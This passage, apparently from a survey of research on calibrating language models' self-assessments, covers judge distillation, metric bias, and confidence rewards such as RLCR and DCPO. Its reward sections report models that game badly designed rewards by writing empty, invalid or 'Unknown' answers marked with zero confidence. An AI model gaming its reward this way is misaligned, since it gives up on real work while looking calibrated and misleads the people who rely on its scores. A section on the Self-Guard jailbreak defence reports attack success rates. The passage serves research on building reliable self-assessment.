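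In the distillation phase, a program takes responses from the first phase and replaces the model's marks with GPT-5.4's scores. The model then trains on these texts with ordinary fine-tuning, but the loss covers only the score tokens. The program selects up to 400 responses, balanced across the five scales and five bands of scores, because very low and very high scores would otherwise be rare. Unlike the Google translator, the model learns to grade from its own current answers.

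The two phases repeat for 15 cycles over the same 160 prompts. For comparison, Zhang, Shan and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning phase alone on about 5,000 prompts, a setup adapted from Damani and colleagues. They measured the results with the formula from the reward, (1 − d/9)². This measure, which they call calibration, captures agreement with the judge regardless of how often answers are right.

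For Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, agreement on the validation set was 0.632 before training, 0.675 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.731 after SEE. The typical gap between mark and score fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. On WildBench, a harder set of real user requests, agreement rose from 0.504 to 0.541 with reinforcement learning alone and to 0.609 with SEE. The two methods had used different batch sizes, but SEE kept most of its lead when Zhang, Shan and colleagues made the batch sizes equal. The methods ranked in the same order for Llama-3-8B-Base, whose agreement on the validation set rose from 0.501 to 0.749. Each result comes from one training run.

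The 160 examples are prompts, not judgments. With 160 prompts per cycle, eight responses to each and 15 cycles, GPT-5.4 had to score about 19,200 responses. The longer run without distillation needed about 80,000, so SEE reduced calls to the judge about fourfold, compared with a thirtyfold reduction in prompts.

Most of the improvement in the marks came from imitation. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues used distillation without reinforcement learning, agreement on WildBench was 0.601, almost as high as with both. But the answers got worse. GPT-5.4 rated their quality on WildBench at 0.464 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.560 for the untrained model and 0.567 for the model trained with both methods. In direct comparisons with the untrained model's answers, however, GPT-5.4 preferred the distilled model's answers nearly half the time. Restricting the loss to the score tokens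 doesn't fully protect the answer, because both depend on the same weights.

### Judges the model had never met

A model trained on one judge's scores might learn only that judge's scoring patterns, so Zhang, Shan and colleagues had two other models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, score the same answers. The table shows how well the Qwen model's marks agreed with each judge's scores on the validation set.

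| Judge | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, used in training | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.651 | 0.670 | 0.709 |

Agreement with Claude improved almost as much as agreement with GPT-5.4, and agreement with Gemini improved a little over half as much. SEE also came first with both new judges on the other three test sets. Most of what the model learned was therefore not specific to GPT-5.4. It could still be specific to language-model judges, since no people rated the answers in these tests.

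Zhang, Shan and colleagues conclude that training elicits an ability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. Their main evidence is the untrained model's performance. Given only a few examples of the format, it reached 0.632 on the validation set, and the judge's score was among its five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice of five.

Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though. If most of a judge's scores fall in a narrow range, a model can agree with the judge fairly well, and often have the right digit among its top five, by always writing the same typical scores without assessing anything. The untrained model shows this pattern in two published examples. It got a question about a rifle wrong and gave poor advice about a crashing program, and both times it marked itself 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave the two answers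 1 and 2 for correctness. After training, the model's answer to the second question was mediocre and its marks reflected this, with a 5 for correctness against the judge's 4.

The speed of learning is better evidence for the claim, since 160 prompts cover few subjects. It also fits the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models can often tell right answers from wrong ones without special training. But the distillation phase could include up to 6,000 responses with the judge's scores filled in, enough to teach the model a good deal about how GPT-5.4 grades. The experiments make it likely that the untrained model had some relevant knowledge, but they don't show how much of the final skill came from it.

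### A tag for harmful answers

A mark can also determine whether a user sees the answer. *SELF-GUARD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024; first released in October 2023) trains a model to end every response with the tag [harmful] or [harmless]. A short program then removes the [harmless] tag and delivers the response, or replaces a response tagged [harmful] with a fixed message. The method is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The model can base the tag on its finished response, whereas a model that refuses has to decide from the request.

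The training has two stages. In tag learning, the model studies examples from datasets of toxic and harmless text and learns to explain why each is harmful or harmless before stating the conclusion. The labels came from the datasets, and a language model wrote the explanations. In behavior learning, the model trains on questions and answers with the correct tag at the end. The harmless ones came from a public collection, and GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful ones. Models that skipped behavior learning never added the tag. One model let through 18.9% of jailbreak attempts without tag learning, compared with 7.2% with it.

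The main test used 200 harmful questions with several kinds of jailbreak. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 61.1% to 5.2% for Vicuna-v1.1, an open chatbot, and from 57.8% to 7.2% for the later Vicuna-v1.5. Many of the remaining cases were harmless answers to harmful questions, such as advice on empathy in reply to a request about promoting intolerance, so the tag was right and they should not have counted as successful attacks. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 1% of their original values.

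Self-Guard did less well on a broader set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Vicuna-v1.1's rate fell only from 56.1% to 38.2%. This set included requests for legal, financial and medical advice, which OpenAI's policy restricted but which were not harmful as the training labels defined it. The model had learned to tag according to those labels, so applying a different policy required different labels. When Wang and colleagues added examples of these subjects to the tag-learning data, the rate fell to 8.6%.

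The better of two separate open filters available at the time lowered Vicuna-v1.1's rate on the same set by 6 percentage points, while Self-Guard lowered it by 18. LLaMA-2-Chat, a model with extensive safety training, resisted these jailbreaks much better than Vicuna-v1.5 with Self-Guard and did slightly better in the main test. But it refused more harmless requests, turning down 14.5% of a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Adding Self-Guard to LLaMA-2-Chat reduced this to 11%.

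The words used for the tags made little difference, as with the translator's digits. "Cat" and "dog" worked as well as "harmful" and "harmless". But no other check follows the tag, so a wrong tag goes uncaught. Wang and colleagues accept that there could always be some prompt that leads the model to write a harmful answer and tag it [harmless].

### Errors the mark inherits

Even a perfect imitation would repeat the judge's mistakes. An imitated mark can be written as

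mark = quality + judge's error + imitation error.

More training can reduce the imitation error, but the judge's error is part of the target, so the model learns it too.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, measured one such error in MetricX-24 QE, a successor to the judge that the Google translator imitated. They took professional translations that they treated as free of errors and joined consecutive segments into longer and longer passages. The scores fell as the passages grew, even though the quality stayed the same. Between one segment and five, the score dropped by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language. A minor translation error lowers the score by about 4 points. The other five judges they tested also tended to score longer passages lower. They traced MetricX's bias to its training data, in which long translations without errors were rare. Adjusting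 for length during the judge's training largely removed the effect. A translator that learned its marks from the uncorrected judge would learn to mark down long passages too.

Different judges would pass on different errors to a model. In another experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested judges on pairs of translations of the same text, one shorter and one longer, that two professional annotators had agreed were equally good. For translations from English, MetricX-24 QE favored the shorter one 56% of the time, while Gemini-2.5-Flash favored the longer one 59% of the time.

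Selecting by the mark makes such errors worse, because a candidate can win by being overrated as well as by being good. If marks and true quality both follow bell curves across the candidates, with correlation ρ, the best-marked of 1,024 candidates will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average mark but only 3.2 × ρ above the average quality. The real gain is about 2.0 standard deviations at the judge's correlation of 0.63 and about 1.3 at the mark's 0.41, and the rest of the winner's apparent lead is error.

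This may explain why using the Google translator's marks to choose among its translations made them worse. The correlations come from translations of many different source texts. They are probably lower among candidate translations of a single sentence, where differences in difficulty between sentences can't contribute to the correlation. The gain from selection is also measured relative to an average sample, but the selected translation was compared with the model's most probable translation, which is usually better than a random sample. If the gain is smaller than that difference, the selected translation is worse than the most probable one.

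Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied how choosing translations with one metric changes their scores on that metric and others. They sampled 20 English–Chinese translations per sentence and chose among them by minimum Bayes risk, comparing them with a different metric each time. Choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6. Choosing with BLEURT raised BLEURT to 74.3 and lowered COMET to 87.1. Choosing with either of two language models as the judge also raised that judge's score while lowering others. They found the same inflation when they compared COMET with human ratings.

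They also found that selection inflates the scores of related metrics, though less strongly, so checking the result with a second metric may not reveal the problem. This is consistent with COMET's favorable scores for the translations that human raters had marked down. SEE's test on unseen judges also calls for caution, because GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini may share preferences that people don't. Using a metric to filter training data caused less distortion than using it to select outputs, and most metrics showed an improvement from the filtered data.

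In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the competition's organizers warn that their automatic ranking may favor systems that use quality-estimation reranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. They say a ranking by human raters will replace it.

Developers can reduce the inherited error by choosing a better-informed judge for training. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that metrics with access to a reference translation still beat large language models at scoring single segments. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a reference also weakens the bias against long passages. References are rarely available when a translator is in use, but a judge can have them when it scores the model's own translations during training, so the model could learn from better scores than any judge could give it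 later.

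## Stated probabilities trained to match the chance of being right

When a program can check the answer, a model can be trained without a judge to predict whether its answer is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to do this for arithmetic. They measured how often the model solved each type of addition and subtraction problem, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each followed by that success rate as a stated confidence. These labels were crude. "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low number because GPT-3 found most two-digit multiplications hard. Lin and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but fine-tuning was easier with the tools OpenAI offered. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chatbots tuned on human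 feedback could often state useful confidence numbers without special training. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the model's own answer probabilities, estimated from ten samples per question.

Tian and colleagues also compared probabilities stated in the same response as the answer with probabilities that the model gave in a second round of dialogue. For ChatGPT, the single response had the lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.068 against 0.131), science questions (0.234 against 0.340) and TruthfulQA (0.389 against 0.431), so a second prompt did not improve calibration here. However, the errors on science questions and TruthfulQA were too large for the stated probabilities to be reliable.

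### One reward for the answer and the number

Damani and colleagues, at MIT, built the kind of training that Lin and colleagues had suggested. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write four labeled parts: its reasoning, a final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The longer of their two prompts tells the model to list specific doubts in the analysis and not to repair the answer. A program then compares the answer with the known one and computes

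R = a − (q − a)²,

where q is the stated confidence and a is the outcome, 1 or 0. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward and the second is the Brier score with its sign reversed. A smaller matter, the layout, has a reward of its own, which the model earns by writing all four parts in order.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
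| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training algorithm is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual choice for RLVR. Here the model writes 32 responses to each question, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the 32. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

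### The theorem, worked through

It is not obvious that this reward favors good answers. A model could improve its Brier score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and marking them 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the strategy doesn't pay. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

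For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25.

Other combinations of the same ingredients fail. The Brier term alone gives an honest model −p(1 − p), which is 0 for an answer that is surely wrong and −0.25 for an even chance. If a logarithmic score replaces the squared one, the expected reward under honesty becomes

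p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A model that expects to be right 60% of the time would then do better to write nonsense and mark it 0.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier term alone | Correctness plus logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
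| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weight on correctness also matters. If a right answer earns λ instead of 1, the expected reward with the squared term is λp − p(1 − p), and its slope in p is λ − 1 + 2p. This slope is never negative if λ is at least 1, so RLCR's weight of 1 is the smallest that works. With the logarithmic term, the slope is λ + ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ can keep it from becoming negative.

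Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the result to any pair of smooth functions f(q), the reward for a right answer, and g(q), the reward for a wrong one. The pair never favors a dishonest number or a worse answer exactly when f(0) is at least g(0) and

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1.

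For RLCR, f′(q) is 2(1 − q) and g′(q) is −2q, so both ratios equal −2.

They also connect such rewards to the threshold scoring of Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A stated confidence q can be read as a rule to answer at every threshold t below q and abstain at every threshold above it. Multiplying the scores at each threshold by 2(1 − t) makes a right answer worth 2(1 − t) and a mistake worth −2t. Adding these up over all thresholds from 0 to q gives the RLCR rewards, which are 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)², for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. An honest q maximizes the expected reward because the model then answers at exactly those thresholds where answering has a positive expected score.

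The theorem identifies the best strategy, but training may not find it.

### Tests on the subject of training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to work from incomplete evidence. The main test used 1,000 other questions with both needed paragraphs present.

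| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

RLVR and RLCR differ in accuracy by nine questions in 1,000, which could be chance, but the difference in calibration is far too large to be chance. The RLVR model had never learned to state a confidence, so a program appended a sentence asking for one. The model almost always wrote a number close to 1, so its Brier score of 0.37 matches its share of wrong answers.

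Much of RLCR's improvement comes from no longer claiming certainty on every answer. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always wrote 0.62 would have an ECE of almost 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. That Brier score is already 0.13 better than RLVR's, and RLCR's 0.21 improves on it by only 0.03. The AUROC of 0.69 confirms that RLCR's stated probabilities carry some information about individual answers, but a fairly modest amount.

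The RLCR model did better on a check of consistency. When a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, at most one can be right, so its average confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered tightly around 1.

Results in mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, the RLCR model solved 72.7% of the problems in three test sets and the RLVR model solved 72.9%. The ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR. However, the RLCR model's analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of a solution. Damani and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 solutions, and fine-tuned the model on these before RLCR. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and the ECE fell to 0.08, with accuracy at 72.2%.

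The gains on HotpotQA varied between models. RLCR reduced the ECE from RLVR's 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. Both models had an AUROC of 0.58, well below the 0.69 of Qwen2.5-7B.

RLCR's probabilities were also slightly more accurate than those of a separate classifier trained on the RLVR model's answers, when tested on the subject RLCR was trained on. They were much less accurate on other subjects, but still more accurate than the classifier's.

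### What the written analysis contributes

RLCR changes both the reward and the output format, since the model also writes an analysis before stating its probability. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis and asked the RLVR model to write one.

| Model | Analysis | Average tokens | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
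| RLCR | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| RLVR | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| RLVR | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR used less than half as many tokens and still had a quarter of RLVR's calibration error. But the model had trained with the analysis throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how well it would have done if it had learned to write its probability directly.

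Another experiment suggests that the analysis mostly spells out clues already in the solution. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, some from RLVR solutions and others from RLCR output, including the analysis but not the final number. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the two kinds did about equally well.

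Averaging the probabilities from several analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the probabilities were usually close together. They differed more when the model wrote new solutions to the same question, which is encouraging for best-of-N selection.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The failures the theorem predicts occur in practice. When Damani and colleagues continued training the RLVR model with the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its Brier score and ECE were perfect.

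In a guessing game designed to test the logarithmic term, the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the squared term, it guessed right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic term, it settled on giving the invalid answer with a stated probability of 0 in nearly every round. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version of RLCR reached 59.5% accuracy, less than three points below the standard version, and showed no sign of deliberate mistakes.

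Tan and colleagues did find them on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the MIT group's model, with 13 rewards on four datasets. These were the mathematics datasets BigMath and DeepMath, and HotpotQA with and without missing paragraphs. They divided the test questions by difficulty and sampled 16 responses to each question. The table gives the accuracy for some of the rewards.

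| Reward | BigMath, hardest | DeepMath, easiest | HotpotQA with gaps, easiest | HotpotQA with gaps, hardest | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness, doubled Brier term | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness, logarithmic term | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
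| Correctness, 0.19 × logarithmic term | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Brier–logarithmic hybrid | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

Doubling the Brier term makes the expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative for any answer with less than an even chance of being right. The logarithmic term raises that break-even point to about 0.65, and it did more damage. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, both rewards hurt performance most, in relative terms, on the hardest questions, as expected if the model gives up where it is likely to fail. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

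The algebra doesn't predict every case. The doubled Brier term wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but barely changed it on the hardest BigMath problems, even though the model solves fewer than a third of those. Tan and colleagues do not settle exactly when a model will learn the trick.

Reducing the weight of the logarithmic term made it harmless. At a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the expected reward falls as p rises only where p is below 1/203. A developer can remove this exception by not letting the stated confidence go below 1/203.

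Several of the 13 rewards satisfy the theorem but differ in how they penalize overstating and understating the probability. RLCR's expected loss from a misstated probability is (q − p)², which is the same whether the model overstates or understates by 0.2. Other rewards penalize one direction more heavily, and the models trained with them mostly erred in the other direction, as intended. Rewarding correctness alone, which does not penalize the stated probability, produced the most overconfident models.

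Tan and colleagues report that all the rewards that satisfy the theorem led to similar accuracy, but on DeepMath the hybrid's accuracy was 20 points lower than that of correctness alone. The hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. One possible reason for the gap is that a right answer earns little extra reward once the model has learned to state low confidence. At a stated confidence of 0.1, being right instead of wrong adds 1 to the reward under correctness alone, 0.2 under RLCR and only 0.11 under the hybrid. The best strategy is the same for all three, but the hybrid gives a much weaker incentive to improve on hard problems.

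### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration jointly puts the two in conflict. Their proof assumes that a model's average confidence on a question exceeds its accuracy, and that it tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. The model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer high-confidence answers, but those answers are more often right. The change that improves calibration fastest therefore partly opposes the change that improves accuracy fastest.

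The proof treats the confidence attached to each response as fixed, so the model can lower its average confidence only by changing which responses it writes. A model that states its confidence can also keep the answer and write a smaller number. Even with the number fixed at q, RLCR's expected reward is 2pq − q², which still rises with p, the chance of being right. The two terms of the reward can favor different responses, as the proof shows, but their sum never favors a less accurate answer.

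A more practical reason to separate them is that RLCR gives each response a single reward, which affects every token in it. Suppose a model writes four right answers and marks three of them 0.9 and the fourth 0.3. The first three each get a reward of 0.99 and the fourth gets 0.51, so the fourth has an advantage of −0.36. Training then makes its correct reasoning less likely along with its poor estimate.

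Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the method of Ma and colleagues, avoids this. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then the number, with no analysis in between. The reasoning and answer tokens receive the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. The confidence tokens receive

−|q − T|, with T = ½g + ½a,

where g is the share of right answers in the group. If six of eight responses are right, the target T is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The group's share is a steadier signal than a single outcome, while the response's own outcome teaches the model to distinguish between answers to the same question. The program computes the advantages for the two rewards separately and applies each one only to its own tokens. In the example of the four right answers, the reasoning would have an advantage of zero in all four responses. The separation has limits: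 as *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out, both rewards still train the same weights.

Tan and colleagues object that the confidence reward uses an absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some question and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It should give each answer a mark of 0.7. But the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the mark with the smallest average absolute difference is 0.85. A squared difference would fix this, because it is smallest on average when the mark equals the average of the targets, which is exactly 0.7. Neither version would fully reward a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because an answer it knows to be right should get a mark of 1, but the target is still 0.85.

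DCPO did well in the experiments despite this. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of competition and textbook problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, no confidence requested | 60.4% | – |
| RLVR, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matched RLVR's accuracy, and its calibration was slightly better than RLCR's. Removing the separation but keeping the rest of the method lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the ECE to 0.258. Using only the group's share as the target kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised the ECE to 0.209, and using only the response's own outcome gave an accuracy of 58.7% and an ECE of 0.138.

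On three sets of programming problems, average accuracy was 51.4% with RLVR, 48.2% with RLCR and 51.5% with DCPO.

### Whether a joint reward costs accuracy

RLCR's losses in mathematics came mainly from the hardest tests. On MATH-500 it scored 90.2%, close to RLVR's 90.4%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it solved 32.8% of the problems, compared with 42.5% for RLVR, or 40.0% when the RLVR model also had to state its confidence. The weak incentive at low confidence would produce this pattern, since a model that has learned to state a confidence of 0.1 on such problems earns little extra reward for solving one. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap amounts to two or three problems.

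A later comparison found no such loss. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the same collection. They averaged results over eight mathematics tests, including three years of the AIME with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
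| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

RLCR was the most accurate of the three and the best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while DCPO had the lowest ECE. In the same comparison, a method that first trains the answers with RLVR and then trains only the confidence reached an accuracy of 65.6%, an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.17, so training the two completely separately offered no clear advantage either.

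Damani and colleagues had tried something similar on HotpotQA. They started from the RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the number. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was 0.53, below RLCR's 0.69. They suspect that a model already trained with RLVR is a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge help each other.

Together, these results make a general conflict between accuracy and calibration unlikely. A joint reward may still slow learning on very hard problems, and the size of the slowdown may depend on training details.

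One such detail is a division in GRPO. The standard version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show what this does to a group with only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses has the higher one, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower.

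Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the size of the differences between them. If a group has four right answers, three marked 0.9 and one marked 0.8, the last has an advantage of −1.73, the same as if the model had marked it 0. A proper scoring rule works because it penalizes large errors more than small ones, so the division can undo part of what the theorem guarantees.

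He and colleagues encountered the problem in a different kind of training, in which the prompt states the required accuracy and the model either answers or abstains. An earlier attempt with standard GRPO produced models that ignored the requirement. After they removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to adjust to the required accuracy. As the requirement rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstentions rose from 19% to 49% of questions, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the required 90%.

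Damani and colleagues left the division out of RLCR. Ma and colleagues include it in their formulas, which may have put RLCR at a disadvantage in their tests. The division can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Luo and colleagues give the same formula and found no loss.

### The numbers a model starts with

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that almost never states a confidence below 0.9 can't learn that 0.4 would have earned more. In the 2026 paper *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for example, an RLCR-style reward left the average stated confidence of Qwen3-14B at 0.91 to 0.93 through 437 training steps on TriviaQA, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs had received little tuning, so they are weak evidence against the method. Ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the ECE to 0.031.

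Before any calibration training, Wang, Luo and colleagues found, three recent open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. They prove that the push toward or away from a number is proportional to how often the model writes it:

change in the score of number i ∝ πᵢ × (uᵢ − U),

where πᵢ is the probability of writing that number, uᵢ is its expected reward and U is the average over all numbers. A number with a probability of 0.001 gets almost no push, however good it would be. The numbers tend to stay bunched at a few values even after RLCR or DCPO, as Fan and colleagues also observed. The average can then look acceptable while the marks barely respond to difficulty. Accuracy after RLCR was 39.1% lower on a hard set of science and mathematics problems than on MATH-500, but the average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

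Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes 50 responses to each training question.
2. A program replaces the stated confidence in each response with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 responses that were right, and 1 or 0 for the response itself.
3. The program selects equally many responses for each value of this target, because most of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
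4. The model trains on the confidence tokens of all selected responses, but on the reasoning and answers of the right ones only, so it learns to doubt its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

DCPO uses the same target. The first half of the target resembles the labels that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3, but it uses a success rate for each question instead of each type of problem. Here the model learns the target through the logarithmic loss of fine-tuning instead of an absolute difference.

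CalibSFT alone brought the ECE on the eight mathematics tests to 0.14, the same as RLCR, but accuracy was 58.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 59.3%. CalibSFT followed by RLCR reached 67.2% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.86 and an ECE of 0.09, all better than RLCR alone. DCPO's AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85 and its ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged.

The format of the stated confidence mattered less than the starting point. With RLCR alone, two-decimal probabilities and steps of 0.05 both gave an ECE of 0.14, whole numbers from 0 to 9 gave 0.15, and the words "low", "medium" and "high" gave 0.18. After CalibSFT, two-decimal probabilities had the lowest error, 0.09 compared with 0.12 for steps of 0.05, so the extra precision helped only once the model had learned to use more of the available numbers.

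## Confidence read from the probability of a reserved token

A model that writes its confidence as a number samples that number from a probability distribution and discards the rest of the distribution. Suppose that after a certain answer it would write 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time. A program that reads the probabilities can compute the average, 0.7, and get the same result every time. Developers simplify this with a token readout, in which they reserve one or two tokens and train the model so that the tokens' probabilities after an answer express its confidence.

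### What sampling costs

Fan and colleagues, who developed CREDO, give two reasons to compute the mark instead of sampling it. One is that a sampled number adds its own variance to the error. Let q be the number a model writes after a given answer, q̄ its average over repeated samples and v its variance. For any target t, the expected squared error is

E[(q − t)²] = (q̄ − t)² + v.

In the example, v is 0.01, so sampling adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, whatever the target is. The model can avoid this added error only by always writing the same number after the same answer. This need not be harmful, because the model can still write different numbers after different answers. An operator can also turn sampling off and always take the most probable number.

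The other reason is that a computed mark changes smoothly with the model's weights, so training can follow the exact gradient of its error. The gradient measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and training normally moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. A slight change to a weight makes the model slightly more or less likely to write "0.8", but a sampled "0.8" is still "0.8", so its squared error has no gradient. RLCR and DCPO therefore reward the number after the model has written it, which teaches the model only about the numbers it tries.

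This argument doesn't apply to every written number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, read the model's probability πᵢ for each whole number i from 0 to 100 and minimize the expected Brier score,

Σᵢ πᵢ (a − i/100)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This loss has an exact gradient. They prove that it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs each number to be a single token. A decimal such as "0.85" takes several, and a program would have to add up every string the model might have written.

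On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, ConfTuner reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Confidence written as a number can therefore be trained with an exact gradient, but this doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### A hundred numbers, but few in use

Stated numbers tend to bunch at a few values, which may be a bigger problem than their variance. Fan and colleagues measure the bunching by the effective number of values, 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers that get each value. A model that writes one number 50% of the time, another 30% and a third 20% has 2.6 effective values. Qwen3-8B had fewer than ten after training with RLVR, RLCR or DCPO, and the bunching was already visible before this training. Because of the bunching, right and wrong answers often get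 the same number, and AUROC counts each such pair as half a success.

RLVR can make this worse. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone, its average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

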